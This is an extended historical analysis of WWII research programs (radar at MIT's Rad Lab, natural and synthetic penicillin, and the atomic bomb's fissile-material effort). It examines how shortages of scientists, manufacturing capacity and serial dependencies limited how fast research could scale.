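Laboratories could get more done with scarce scientists by giving them more help. Of the Rad Lab's 1,915 male employees in March 1944, about half had no staff rating. According to his secretary, Oppenheimer thought about his recruits at Los Alamos in a similar way and discussed "how one man's brilliance might mobilize another's rather more pedestrian abilities."

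Employers also relied on very young graduates, and some thought them better than older staff at the new kinds of work. A General Electric official testified that 30 percent of the graduate electrical engineers at the important companies in his field were between 22 and 25, and Compton called microwave radar a "young man's game". Both men were pleading for deferments, so they had reason to exaggerate. But young engineers plausibly did have an advantage in radar, because microwave techniques were so new that few older engineers had experience with them.

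The Army could supply technically trained people too. From 1943 its Special Engineer Detachment assigned enlisted men who were skilled machinists or had some college science to the Manhattan Project. About 1,800 of them were working at Los Alamos by August 1945. Outside such schemes the Army often made little use of its scientists' training. Delo analysed replies from 15,157 scientists and engineers who had served in uniform. By his scale, the services had made poor technical use of 14 percent and no technical use of 23 percent. Among draftees, the two groups together made up 48 percent. Delo thinks that fewer than 50,000 scientists served in uniform, so the services may have hardly used the training of up to 18,000. Only about half of the people who were sent the questionnaire returned it, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Even so, the shortage of scientists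 was partly a failure to put them in the right jobs.

The project also used pay to attract them. The Manhattan District's personnel history, the Army report that Wellerstein used for his employment figures, describes recruiting during a "critical shortage of manpower" and in competition with better-known war programs. The project's scientists came through contracts with universities and firms, or because their employers released them, so most already had jobs. University researchers probably received the largest raises on the project, partly to make up for lost academic privileges and partly to match what their colleagues in industry earned. Many asked for more than the Army thought justified, but it paid "because the project could not succeed without their services."

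Higher pay moved scientists between employers without increasing the total supply. The Army also got craftsmen from other employers. It borrowed electricians for ninety days, and the War Manpower Commission made firms release machinists and toolmakers to the project even when those firms had urgent war work of their own.

### Programs competing for the same physicists

Los Alamos opened in 1943, after other war projects had hired many of the nuclear physicists it needed. Seidel, in *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*, lists the main competitors as the Rad Lab, Chicago's plutonium laboratory and Ernest Lawrence's uranium project at Berkeley. Oppenheimer tried to recruit 33 physicists and got 15. Harvard wouldn't release John van Vleck, although Conant was its president, and Lawrence kept Franz Kurie at Berkeley.

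Oppenheimer's easiest recruits came from a project that had just closed. Robert Wilson's team at Princeton had been developing a way to separate uranium until Lawrence, convinced his own method was better, shut the work down. Wilson remembered his group as "a research team without a problem", and they went to Los Alamos together. Nobody had told Henry Smyth, the physicist in charge of them, and he complained to Conant. After that, Conant agreed to approach the head of a department or laboratory before Oppenheimer approached its staff.

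Physicists moved in both directions between the Rad Lab and Los Alamos. Robert Bacher, a Cornell physicist on leave at the Rad Lab, agreed to go to Los Alamos, while his colleague I. I. Rabi stayed with radar and only advised the bomb laboratory. Felix Bloch joined Los Alamos from Stanford and then resigned to work on radar. Besides the shortage of physicists, recruiters had to deal with Groves's wish that the scientists serve as Army officers, to which both Bacher and Rabi objected. *Establishing Los Alamos*, from the Energy Department's office for scientific information (OSTI), describes the letter in which Conant and Groves then promised that the laboratory would stay civilian through 1943.

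Adding up the staff growth of the separate programs counts people like Bacher twice. Foreign scientists did add to the American total, though Britain had to do without the British scientists who joined Los Alamos at the start of 1944. Gosling notes that one of them, Rudolf Peierls, strengthened the theory group after Edward Teller left it to work on the hydrogen bomb.

### The students nobody trained

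Reallocation also took people out of teaching and study. Time's *Technical Deferment* quotes the head of the University of Glasgow warning Americans that a country can make a chemist into a soldier but "you cannot turn a fighting man into a chemist." In December 1942 the Army started a program that sent soldiers to universities to study engineering, medicine and languages, but it cut the program drastically in February 1944, when it was short of infantry. Stone concludes in *Student Draft Deferment and US Higher Education* that the United States left the war without a robust stock of scientific manpower because neither working scientists nor science students had been exempt from service.

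In *Science The Endless Frontier*, his report to the president, Bush (1945) estimated that about 150,000 students who would otherwise have earned bachelor's degrees in science and technology had not done so. He expected the shortfall in advanced degrees to reach about 17,000 by 1955, about an eighth of the 137,000 research scientists that a presidential board estimated the country had in 1947. The shortfall would appear so late because a doctorate took at least six years from college entry, so even students who left high school in 1945 couldn't finish one before 1951. Bush called the number of trained scientists the "real ceiling" on new knowledge and its uses. He was arguing for federal scholarships and so had a reason to stress the shortage, but the delay follows from the length of the training.

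Others thought that training took even longer. A chemistry dean wrote to Bush in 1940 that the country could hardly produce a trained scientist in much less than ten years, though it could make great progress with machine tools in two. Delo estimated twelve years or more, counting the experience a scientist needs to become fully effective. The Rad Lab existed for only five years, so no training program could have ended any shortage of senior researchers it met in 1942 before the war was over.

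It is hard to say when the supply recovered, because demand never returned to its old level. The GI Bill, which paid for veterans' education, brought many former soldiers into college after 1945. But as OSRD closed down, Time reported that the military was prepared to spend $135 million to $175 million a year on research, compared with about $30 million for all American universities before the war. In 1951 the American Institute of Physics listed more than five times as many jobs as the year before and had 16 percent fewer applicants. By then the Korean War was also driving up demand, so the wartime gap in training explains only part of that shortage. Bush's forecast nevertheless implied that the war would affect the supply of researchers for about twice as long as the war itself lasted.

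### Apollo drew on a larger pool

Apollo depended more on engineers than on physicists, and there were far more engineers. In 1941 the country had an estimated 57,800 electrical engineers alone. The share of American scientists and engineers who worked on space can't be calculated from NASA's records of contractor staff, which don't separate engineers from machinists and clerks, but a rough upper limit can. Scientists and engineers made up 45 percent of the staff at NASA's human spaceflight center in 1963. Their share at contractors must have been lower, because contractors did far more manufacturing. If it had been 45 percent across all of NASA's contractors and civil servants at their peak, the agency would have been using fewer than 190,000 scientists and engineers. The Engineers Joint Council had expected the country to have 337,000 engineers by 1950, and it surely had more in 1965. Even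 this overestimate puts NASA's share at little more than half, compared with the nearly three-quarters of physicists on war work in 1942.

Apollo also lasted long enough for training to matter. A student who started an engineering degree in the autumn after Kennedy's speech could graduate in 1965 and still have four years to work on the landing. *NASA Engineers and the Age of Apollo* describes several engineers who joined early in their careers. One former Navy pilot studied civil engineering on the GI Bill, graduated in 1962, joined the Army engineers who were designing the Kennedy Space Center and moved to NASA in 1964. Another engineer started at a NASA center in 1960 with his master's thesis unfinished, and later worked toward a doctorate at Stanford on a NASA fellowship. These biographies show people entering the program almost straight from university. Earlier military programs had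 paid for some of them to study, and NASA was paying to train others. A few biographies can't establish how young or inexperienced the whole workforce was.

Kennedy had still warned that Apollo might pull people from other work that was short of them. Such warnings are weaker evidence than the 1941 count, because employers complain of shortages in most booms. Wartime physics is unusual because the records also show how much of the profession the government had already taken.

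### How firm a ceiling

These figures are strong evidence that a country can't keep doubling the number of experienced researchers in a field for long. In the spring of 1941, physics had room for about two doublings, and most of that growth happened within a year. After that, the number could grow only as fast as universities trained people, and in physics each doubling took over a decade. This limit applies to researchers who need ten years of preparation. Whether it applies to AI systems that developers can copy is a separate question.

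The same figures are much weaker evidence about research output, because nobody measured the quality of the late recruits well. Suppose 1,700 physicists were on war work in 1941 and 5,100 a year later, as the 1941 estimate implies. If the 3,400 newcomers were as good as the first group, research capacity tripled. If each did half as much, it doubled, and if each did a tenth as much, it grew by only a fifth. Baxter believed differences in ability were very large, writing that "one outstanding man will succeed where ten mediocrities will simply fumble." But he also reports how quickly young graduates learned radar, and he offers no measurements for either view. Delo's survey measured how well the services had used people's training, not how good those people were.

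In the spring of 1944, while he was fighting to keep his staff, OSRD's director, Bush, was "quite ready, indeed eager" to cut its marginal projects. This is one hint that losing some scientists would have harmed the war effort less than you would expect from their numbers, and that a larger pool might have added less too.

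## Program histories: radar and penicillin, from laboratory to use

Unlike payrolls, histories of particular devices or drugs can show when extra scientists ran out of work they could start on at once, because they often record what people were waiting for. This section covers radar and penicillin because OSRD backed both and both reached the troops in time to matter. Penicillin also allows a rough comparison within one program, between growing the drug and synthesizing it.

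### Radar: a working set within weeks

A radar set sends out a short pulse of radio waves and times the echo. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond and have to go out and come back, so an echo that arrives after 100 microseconds comes from a target 15 kilometres away. The set finds the target's direction by concentrating the waves into a beam, whose width in degrees is roughly

θ ≈ 70 × λ / D

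where λ is the wavelength and D is the diameter of the antenna. For a ten-degree beam at a wavelength of 1.5 metres, which early airborne sets used, an aircraft would need an antenna more than ten metres across. At 10 centimetres, a 70-centimetre dish is enough.

The British cavity magnetron supplied enough power at that wavelength, which no American source had done. NDRC's Microwave Committee and the Tizard mission worked out the structure of the American program over about three weeks in the autumn of 1940, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The hardest component had arrived ready-made, so the American timeline leaves out the British research behind it and is an incomplete measure of how fast a country can develop a new device.

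The Rad Lab started work on 10 November 1940. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the Rad Lab's scientists were testing a primitive set with two dish antennas on the roof of an MIT building by December. Gross and Sampat describe them testing new sets from the roofs by January 1941. In February the Army asked for experimental sets for its planes. This request came about three months after the laboratory started work, and the staff had numbered only 30 in December. Even with the thousands of people who joined later, this stage could hardly have been much shorter.

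The laboratory's radar sets reached combat in 1942, including some that let patrol aircraft find surfaced submarines. Their full effect came later. By MIT Lincoln Laboratory's count, aircraft with such sets destroyed 25 German submarines in September and October 1943, almost three years after the wartime laboratory opened and more than two and a half years after the Army's first request.

### Why the factories needed so long

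OSRD's leaders at first expected production to be fairly simple. Researchers would hand over a breadboard model, a rough working version of the circuit, and manufacturers would turn it out in quantity. Gross and Sampat, drawing on the radar historian Henry Guerlac, explain why this failed. Very few companies had the facilities and experience to make radar, and those were busy with other war contracts. Hundreds of subcontractors made the parts, and somebody had to coordinate them. Each manufacturer had to learn what the device was for and train its engineers to develop production methods. It also needed detailed specifications, test equipment and special tools, and a small trial order before the Army or Navy placed a large one. Some firms had to invent new ways of packing and shipping the product.

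Many of these steps were serial, meaning that one could not start until another had finished, so extra staff did not shorten the sequence. A firm can't design its tools before it has drawings, and it can't make good drawings until its engineers understand the set. The Rad Lab and the manufacturers saved time by overlapping the work where they could. Companies sent engineers to the laboratory to study a device and prepare the drawings, and the partners then built and tested prototypes before anyone set up a production line. In the last years of the war, manufacturers' engineers often worked on a project from start to finish, while the researchers followed it into the factory. This took a great deal of the researchers' time. By 1943 much of the laboratory's effort had moved to engineering, production and deployment, though some fundamental research continued.

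The War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945), a report by the agency that allocated materials and factory capacity, describes the same shortage from the factories' side. Only a small percentage of the hundreds of prime contractors in radio and radar had the research staff and engineers that radar required, so a few companies had too many orders while many smaller ones had to get by on subcontracts and a shrinking volume of radio work. The Board couldn't do much to spread the radar orders through subcontracting, because engineers kept changing most types of set throughout the life of a contract. (The hundreds of subcontractors Guerlac mentions presumably made standard parts.) Instead, it arranged for companies to lend each other workers. The industry was new, so many of its key employees were young, and the draft took some of them. The factories were therefore competing with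 the laboratories for much the same kind of scarce staff.

The constant design changes show that fast research can disrupt manufacturing, since each improvement interrupts a production line. In his foreword to Baxter's history, Bush describes industrialists as "wary of the abrupt changes that would wreck the mass production" at which the country excelled. The War Production Board also complained that "crash" orders for devices to counter new enemy equipment often upset carefully arranged schedules. NDRC had started its own work on jamming enemy radar shortly after Pearl Harbor, and the Harvard laboratory that did it grew to about 800 people. Past some point, a larger radar laboratory might have slowed deliveries by producing new designs faster than the factories could absorb them, but there is no good measurement of where that point lay.

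Once firms had learned to make the equipment, output could grow quickly. American factories produced $406 million worth of electron tubes in 1944, eight times as much as in 1941. Microwave tubes rose from 16 percent of the tube program in the last quarter of 1943 to 30 percent in the last quarter of 1944. The Board credits engineering effort, heavy spending on tools and test equipment, and several plant expansions. Output of radio and radar sets in 1944 came within one percent of the year's target.

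By 1945 the military had bought more than $3 billion of radar and another $300 million of jamming equipment. Industry built about $1.5 billion of the radar to designs from the Rad Lab, which developed more than 100 systems. At its peak the laboratory was spending close to $4 million a month. Even at that rate for all five years, it would have spent $240 million, less than a sixth of the value of the radar built to its designs. Doubling radar research without adding factories would have produced much less than twice as much radar.

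### Why scientists went to the front

Before large-scale production, OSRD wanted field tests, and its Engineering and Transition Office had to find a manufacturer for the test batch. A radar test might need only one set, while a rocket test might need thousands of rounds. When officers ran the tests without expert help, they often made up their own procedures, misused the device or drew the wrong conclusions. OSRD found that it had to send scientists along, and it eventually set up an Office of Field Service to do so.

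The scientists at the front and at military bases worked out possible tactics and operating procedures, dealt with installation and maintenance, and trained the crews. They also tried to keep troops from giving up on a device because it had faults the first time they used it, or from trusting it with a job it was not designed for. Most of these accounts come from OSRD's own people, who were unlikely to blame the laboratory for a failed test, but a crew with no experience of radar would plausibly have misjudged the equipment.

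Field testing is hard to speed up with more staff. A radar operator learns how a submarine looks on the screen only when one is within range, and a repairman learns which parts fail in the tropics only after they fail there. More aircraft with radar would have brought in reports faster, but factories had to build the sets first. The Rad Lab opened a branch in Britain, which brought its staff closer to the fighting and probably shortened the delay between a complaint and a fix.

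### Starting before the contract arrived

OSRD was much better at removing administrative delays. Before the war, the federal government had funded little outside research except in agriculture, so the agency had few existing procedures and could write its own. One of its sections would draft a proposal with a plan, possible contractors, a cost and a duration. NDRC voted on proposals at weekly meetings and passed them to Bush for a decision. For urgent work, a section could go directly to Bush and get approval on the spot.

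Bush could then send a letter of intent, which told the contractor to start and promised that a formal contract would follow. According to Stewart, contractors "almost invariably" began work this way, weeks or months before signing the formal contract. The Rad Lab opened several months before MIT and NDRC finished its contract.

The contracts ran for short periods, such as six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work was going well. The short terms must have made it easier to approve projects quickly, since a bad choice would tie up people and money for only half a year. The contractor agreed to investigate a stated problem and deliver a final report by a certain date. The contract described the goal in general terms and left the method to the researchers, so they could change their approach without renegotiating.

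The chemist Linus Pauling (1942) gives an example in a letter to Stewart from the California Institute of Technology on 17 February. He had proposed a meter to measure the oxygen in Navy breathing apparatus, and Bush authorised him to go ahead on 25 July 1941, about five weeks after he first described it. Almost seven months later, he had done three-quarters of the work but still hadn't received the $4,250 contract. OSRD's paperwork could be as slow as any other agency's, but the researchers didn't have to wait for it. This depended on trust, because a university that started work on the basis of a letter was spending its own money until the contract arrived.

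Disputes over patents caused delays that a letter of intent couldn't remove. NDRC's first contracts let the government alone decide who would own any inventions, and several firms refused to sign them. After long negotiations, NDRC gave most industrial contractors the first right to patent their inventions and kept a free license for the government to use them for defense.

These methods saved an uncertain amount of time once per project, and the saving didn't grow with the size of the program. The Rad Lab would have lost several months out of five years if it had waited for its contract. A small job like Pauling's gained proportionally more, because he would otherwise have spent longer waiting than working.

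### Natural penicillin: a hundredfold, and then another hundredfold

When the Oxford pathologist Howard Florey came to the United States in the summer of 1941 to ask for help, his team had shown that penicillin protected infected mice and had tried it on a few patients, but it had too little of the drug. The American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin* describes the team growing mould in baths, bedpans, milk churns and food tins, because the animal experiments and clinical trials required up to 500 litres of mould filtrate a week.

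On 7 August 1941 Florey met Alfred Newton Richards, chairman of OSRD's medical committee, who promised to do what he could to speed up production. The table gives American output over the next four years and the number of patients it could treat, at about a million units per patient.

| Date | Output per month (units) | Patients it could treat |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 10 million | 10 |
| 1942 | 40 million | 40 |
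| May 1943 | about 400 million | 400 |
| May 1944 | 100 billion | 100,000 |
| June 1944 | 117.5 billion | 117,500 |
| June 1945 | nearly 650 billion | 650,000 |

The figures for May 1943 and May 1944 come from Time's *Penicillin Production*, and the rest from Gross and Sampat. Gross and Sampat give 425 million units for December 1943, but that figure almost certainly belongs to the middle of the year. HistoryNet puts output for the whole of 1943 at 21 billion units, and twelve months at 425 million would make only 5 billion. HistoryNet's totals also agree with the War Production Board's statement that output in 1944 was almost 80 times that of 1943. The date affects the growth rate. Output doubled every 1.7 months if it rose from 425 million to 650 billion units in the 18 months from December 1943, or every 2.3 months if the rise took the 24 months from June 1943.

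Penicillin output grew fastest in the year to May 1944, when it rose 250-fold, doubling every month and a half. In the year to June 1945 it doubled about every five months. No budget or payroll series for the crash programs matched the 1944 rate over a full year. But the rates are not really comparable, because penicillin started from almost nothing and its figures measure factory output, not research.

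Research contributed a great deal to the growth in penicillin output. Robert Coghill, who led the penicillin work at the Department of Agriculture's laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, told chemists in 1944 that the laboratory's new methods had speeded up production 150-fold. By then, output had risen about 10,000-fold since 1941. If Coghill's figure covers the same period, better methods account for about seven of the roughly thirteen doublings in output, and additional plants and workers for the other six. This division is rough because his starting point is unclear and he was describing his own laboratory's achievement.

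The individual improvements were fairly simple. The Peoria researchers fed the mould corn steep liquor, a waste product of making cornstarch, and the yield rose sharply. They also tested other moulds. According to *The Discovery of Penicillin*, one from a cantaloupe in a local market produced six times as much penicillin as Alexander Fleming's original strain, and manufacturers adopted it. In Time's account, the largest gain came from growing the mould throughout a deep tank rather than in small flasks, which cut its shortest growing cycle from six days to three and saved much of the labor.

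Tanks were difficult to run. If bacteria got in, they destroyed all the penicillin within three hours, so a single leak could ruin thousands of gallons. Even a successful batch was only a few thousandths of one percent penicillin. Pfizer already knew how to grow mould on a large scale. It had been using a mould to make citric acid for food and drinks since 1919, according to *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History*, and had used deep tanks since 1923, according to Swann's *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II* (1983). In March 1944 Pfizer started producing penicillin in a former ice factory in Brooklyn, with 14 tanks of 9,000 gallons each (National Geographic, *How World War II put penicillin into every pharmacy*).

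Pfizer's prior experience seems to have mattered more than the number of firms. A blog post, *Roy S Koch "shows me the money" on wartime penicillin* (2013), reports monthly figures by firm from a 1958 Federal Trade Commission study. Pfizer made 3.98 billion units in January 1944 and about ten times as much in April, while Merck's output less than doubled. Time's figures imply a national total of about 75 billion units in April, so Pfizer was making roughly half of the country's penicillin, although the program included 21 manufacturers. As with radar, the program depended on a few capable companies, and nobody could build another company with Pfizer's experience in a year.

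Money was not a serious obstacle to building the penicillin plants, which cost about $20 million in all, less than the Manhattan Project was spending every month by the summer of 1943. Using the same Federal Trade Commission study, Swann counts thirteen companies that built plants at their own expense, four that had full government assistance and two that had a mixture. Persuading firms to start was harder. Richards's committee showed them evidence that the drug worked, helped them get antitrust waivers so that they could share results, and asked the War Production Board to find them equipment. Even so, firms sometimes had to compete with the Manhattan Project for equipment, according to MIT Technology Review.

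### Trials that had to wait for the drug

Doctors couldn't test penicillin properly until there was enough of it, and adding doctors or hospitals would not have helped. At the end of 1942 the United States had enough for about 100 patients, according to Short's *Antibacterial Warfare* (2021). The manufacturers agreed to hand their entire supply to OSRD's medical committee. A panel of experts distributed it to selected doctors, who got it free in return for detailed case reports.

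Small amounts of penicillin could also produce misleading or useless results. In 1941 Florey's team treated six severely ill patients with doses that were too low because it had so little of the drug. After a fire at Boston's Cocoanut Grove nightclub killed 492 people in November 1942, Merck rushed out 32 litres of penicillin, and doctors gave 13 burned survivors 5,000 units every four hours. At that rate a patient would have needed a month to receive a million units. The dose was so small that nobody could tell whether the drug had worked.

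Penicillin output had risen by early 1943, and the Army tried the drug at a hospital in Utah that held more than 200 men with orthopaedic wounds. Most of the wounds were infected fractures that the older sulfa drugs hadn't cured. The trial had no comparison group, but its results convinced the Army that penicillin was vital to the war. A second hospital began treating another 200 men in June. Doctors eventually sent in reports on more than 10,000 patients.

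Companies hesitated to build penicillin plants because doctors had barely tested the drug, and doctors couldn't test it further until companies made more. The committee got around this by giving the small early supply to a few good investigators, who produced modest evidence early enough to justify the next round of investment. In *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, Gross and Sampat (2021) conclude from such cases that planners in a crisis may need to consider production and distribution from the earliest stages of research.

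By D-Day, 6 June 1944, the Allies had enough penicillin for their wounded. That was 34 months after Florey's meeting with Richards, about as long as the time between the Rad Lab's opening and the submarine sinkings of autumn 1943. The match is partly luck and depends on the end points chosen, but neither program got from the laboratory to large-scale use in much under three years, even though both started from science that others had already done. Demand for penicillin kept growing, and Time reported in June 1944 that doctors were finding new uses for it faster than manufacturers found new ways to make it.

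### Synthetic penicillin: the same urgency, without the result

In 1941 it was reasonable to favour chemical synthesis over fermentation. The mould was expensive to grow and yielded very little penicillin, with impurities that varied from batch to batch. Short reports that the long-term prospects of fermentation looked doubtful, while biochemists in both countries thought they could synthesize the drug fairly soon.

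OSRD's organised effort started only late in 1943 but then moved quickly. According to Swann's documents, Bush invited the biochemist Hans Clarke on 17 November to chair an advisory committee, and the committee reported two days later with a list of laboratories, though Swann suspects that its members had settled much of this beforehand. *The chemistry of penicillin*, the 1949 summary of the work, has 1,120 pages by more than 60 scientists and covers 23 academic, industrial and government laboratories.

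The chemists had to take many steps in sequence. They couldn't plan a synthesis without knowing the molecule's structure, they couldn't establish the structure without pure samples, and for pure samples they needed mould-grown penicillin, which the Army also wanted. Mistakes also delayed them. Early papers had wrongly reported that the molecule contained no sulfur, and Swann notes that chemists at the drug firm Squibb relied on those papers.

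In late 1943 two Oxford chemists proposed the correct structure, built around an unusual ring of four atoms, but Merck's laboratories couldn't confirm it. Oxford and the Americans were also growing slightly different penicillins, which added to the confusion. X-ray studies at Oxford settled the question only in January 1945. The government withdrew its support that December. Vincent du Vigneaud's team at Cornell made some brown crystals of synthetic penicillin, according to Time's *Man-Made Penicillin*, but the first complete synthesis was John Sheehan's, at MIT in 1957.

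Gross and Sampat, citing Swann, attribute the synthetic program's failure to unexpected scientific difficulties, poor exchange of information between British and American researchers, and a shortage of penicillin to work with. More laboratories might have helped with the first of these problems, but not with the others. OSRD had pursued synthetic and natural penicillin in parallel because nobody knew which approach would work. The synthetic program may have delayed the natural one, however, because manufacturers were reluctant to build fermentation plants that a chemical process might soon make obsolete.

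Raising the mould's yield and synthesizing penicillin both required research, but they responded differently to a rapid increase in effort, probably because partial success was valuable in the first program and nearly worthless in the second. A strain that yielded 20 percent more penicillin meant 20 percent more medicine, whatever happened in the other laboratories, and a simple test showed within days whether a change had worked. Different teams could therefore work on strains, nutrients and tanks at the same time, and their gains multiplied. An incomplete synthesis produced no medicine, even if it was nine-tenths done, and chemists working on the last steps had to wait for the earlier ones.

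Radar was more like natural penicillin than synthetic penicillin, because each improved set was useful by itself and the physics was already known. Bush wrote that the war's weapons developed quickly because scientists were applying an "accumulated backlog of scientific knowledge". The chemists trying to synthesize penicillin had no such backlog, since nobody knew the molecule's structure.

This distinction is much easier to see now than it was in 1941, when the experts expected the chemists to win. Two programs for one drug are also weak evidence for a general rule. The government's organised synthesis program was short, lasting only about two years and ending within a year of chemists settling the structure. Peacetime chemists needed twelve more years to synthesise the drug, but far fewer people were working on it, so their pace is a poor guide to what 23 laboratories could have done had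 they continued.

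## Program histories: the atomic bomb and the shortage of fissile material

Like the doctors who tested penicillin, the designers of the atomic bomb had to wait for their material, which was far harder to make than penicillin. By the end of 1942 American scientists had made 500 micrograms of plutonium, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's account of the project, released within a week of Hiroshima. The plutonium bomb that the project tested two and a half years later used about six kilograms, or about twelve million times as much.

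### Why a bomb needs uranium-235 or plutonium

When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If each split leads to two more, the number of splits doubles every round, and about 80 rounds are enough to split a kilogram. The rounds have to be extremely short, because the energy from the early ones blows the metal apart and stops the reaction. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 most readily, but they take too long, so a bomb has to use fast ones. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) finds that the American program didn't consider a fast-neutron uranium bomb for two years, until British scientists pointed it out. A bomb also needs a minimum amount of material, the critical mass, because a smaller piece loses too many neutrons through its surface.

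Uranium-238, the common form, can't sustain a chain reaction of this kind. Only about one uranium atom in 140 is uranium-235. The two forms behave identically in chemical reactions, so engineers had to separate them by mass, which differs by only about one percent. According to Gosling, a single laboratory instrument in 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram of uranium-235.

Plutonium offered a way around this. Groves (1945) explained in a top-secret memo, *Atomic Fission Bombs*, that a uranium-238 nucleus turns into plutonium after capturing a neutron. Plutonium is a different element, so chemists can separate it from the uranium, and it splits even more readily than uranium-235. But making it takes an enormous number of neutrons, which meant building a nuclear reactor, or "pile", in which a controlled chain reaction runs for months.

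Fermi's Chicago reactor of December 1942 produced almost no plutonium. It ran at half a watt on the first day and at 200 watts ten days later. Smyth estimates that making a kilogram of plutonium a day would require a plant of 500,000 to 1,500,000 kilowatts. Output is proportional to power, so at 200 watts a kilogram would have taken between 7,000 and 21,000 years. Enough for a bomb would have taken about 70,000 years, with a range of 40,000 to 125,000 based on Smyth's figures.

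### From the discovery of fission to the first test

The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in December 1938. The first test took place 79 months later.

| Phase | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery to the first meeting of the Committee on Uranium | Dec 1938 to Oct 1939 | 10 |
| Small research program | Oct 1939 to Dec 1941 | 26 |
| "All out" research, choice of methods | Dec 1941 to Dec 1942 | 13 |
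| Building and starting the plants | Dec 1942 to Feb 1945 | 25 |
| First Hanford plutonium at Los Alamos to the test | Feb 1945 to July 1945 | 5 |

Almost half of this time had passed before the government made a serious commitment. Eleven days after Pearl Harbor, the committee in charge gave Ernest Lawrence $400,000 for his separation method alone, almost as much as the NDRC had spent on all its fission work.

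The small budget caused some of the early delay, because the experiments needed tons of material. In November 1939 the committee asked for four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide. Smyth records that an intermediate-sized reactor experiment was still waiting for materials in February 1941. The Chicago reactor eventually used 400 tons of graphite, six tons of uranium metal and fifty tons of oxide. Shortages of uranium and graphite also delayed its construction, so additional physicists would have lacked the materials to build it sooner.

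Officials forecast the bomb's finishing date more accurately than its cost. In May 1941 a review committee under the physicist Arthur Compton thought a bomb was impossible before 1945. Bush told Roosevelt in March 1942 that it might be ready in 1944, and that December he changed the date to the first half of 1945. In November 1941 Compton's committee estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would cost $50 million to $100 million, but the plants at Oak Ridge cost more than ten times that.

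### Five methods and no pilot plants

On 14 May 1942 Conant wrote to Bush that five ways of making bomb material were about equally likely to succeed. According to Smyth's summary of the memo, Conant estimated that taking all five to the production stage would mean committing $500 million. He feared that dropping any one of them might cause a serious delay, and he thought the Germans might already be ahead.

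| Method | How it works | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | Spins uranium gas so that the lighter atoms collect near the center | Dropped in November 1942 |
| Gaseous diffusion | Pumps uranium gas through a porous barrier, which lighter molecules pass slightly more often | K-25 plant at Oak Ridge, in production from March 1945 |
| Electromagnetic | Bends a beam of charged uranium atoms with a magnet, which deflects the lighter atoms more | Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, in fitful operation from late 1943 |
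| Graphite reactor | Slows neutrons with graphite and turns uranium-238 into plutonium | Three reactors at Hanford, the first in operation from September 1944 |
| Heavy-water reactor | Does the same with heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen | No production reactor, though the project built heavy-water plants as insurance |

The official histories sometimes count four methods, because they treat the two kinds of reactor as one. On 23 May the committee of scientists in charge recommended developing all the methods to the pilot-plant stage while planning full production, because it saw no front-runner. Engineers use a pilot plant, a small working version of a factory, to find faults before building the full-sized one.

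A simple model shows why betting on everything can be sensible. If each method has a probability p of working in time, and the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of n methods works is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each method had an independent 50 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 75 percent with two methods and 97 percent with five. The real methods weren't independent, because the two reactors depended on the same unproven chain reaction and all five methods competed for the same engineers and materials. The fourth and fifth must therefore have raised the chance of success by less than in this calculation.

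On 12 November 1942 Groves, Conant and the rest of the project's policy committee cancelled the centrifuge, because Westinghouse's model had vibrated so badly that its parts kept failing. They also decided to skip pilot plants for the remaining methods and go straight from the laboratory to full scale. Nobody had yet produced a chain reaction, and the Columbia University group working on gaseous diffusion hadn't separated any uranium-235. The chemical company DuPont, which Groves was asking to build the plutonium plants, had told him that mass production by 1945 was possible only under the best of circumstances, and unlikely. On 1 December, the day before Fermi's reactor produced the first chain reaction, DuPont had orders to begin design and construction.

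Engineers built a plutonium reactor of intermediate size, X-10, at Oak Ridge in 1943, but they cooled it with air, while the Hanford reactors used water. Smyth compares designing Hanford's reactors from experience with X-10 to designing the generators of the Grand Coulee Dam from experience with a small generator of a different type. X-10 was a true pilot plant only for the chemical extraction of plutonium. Its chemists found that the compound chosen for the whole process worked badly in the final concentration step, and Hanford switched to another for that step before its plant opened.

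It is hard to judge whether skipping pilot plants saved time overall. Skipping them led to long breakdowns in the electromagnetic plant, from faults that a smaller version would probably have exposed earlier. But building and running a pilot plant would have taken months, and the full-scale plant fell only about four months behind schedule. By that rough comparison, skipping the pilot plant was worthwhile, though it required a lot of rework.

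### The barrier that didn't exist

Gaseous diffusion shows most clearly how one missing component can hold up a huge project. The process works because lighter gas molecules move slightly faster. The uranium was in the form of a gas, uranium hexafluoride, whose two kinds of molecule have masses of 349 and 352, and the most that a single pass through a barrier can enrich it is

√(352/349) ≈ 1.0043

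Each pass therefore raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by less than half a percent. Enriching natural uranium to 90 percent uranium-235 multiplies that ratio by about 1,260, which takes at least ln 1,260 / ln 1.0043, or nearly 1,700, passes in a row. A real plant needs many more because no barrier is perfect.

The barrier had to contain millions of holes per square inch, each too small to see under an ordinary microscope, and survive a very corrosive gas. Nickel was the best candidate material. In November 1942 the project's leaders seriously doubted that anyone could make enough reliable nickel barrier before the war ended, but they approved the plant.

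Site work for the K-25 gaseous diffusion plant began in June 1943, and construction of the main building followed in September. The plans called for fifty four-story structures joined in a U half a mile long, with two million square feet of floor space. At the start of 1944 the barrier still didn't exist in usable quality, and Groves ordered a crash program to develop it. By that summer even the British, who had championed gaseous diffusion, had given up on it. K-25 cost some $500 million and went into production on 12 March 1945, about 18 months after work began on the main building.

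To limit the damage, Groves decided in late summer 1943 that K-25 would enrich uranium only to about 50 percent and pass it to Y-12 for the rest. By the formula above, this cut the minimum number of passes by nearly a third, and it removed the most troublesome part of the plant. The methods that Conant had treated as rivals became steps in one process. Smyth explains that this can be the best arrangement because the early steps handle large amounts of material, so the size and power consumption of the equipment matter most, while the later steps handle small amounts, so ease of operation matters more.

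### Rust in the magnets

On 14 January 1943 Groves told the contractors for the electromagnetic plant that the first "racetrack", an oval of 96 vacuum tanks between giant magnets, had to be running by 1 July. The tank design was still changing. Construction started on 18 February, and draftsmen soon couldn't produce blueprints fast enough to keep up.

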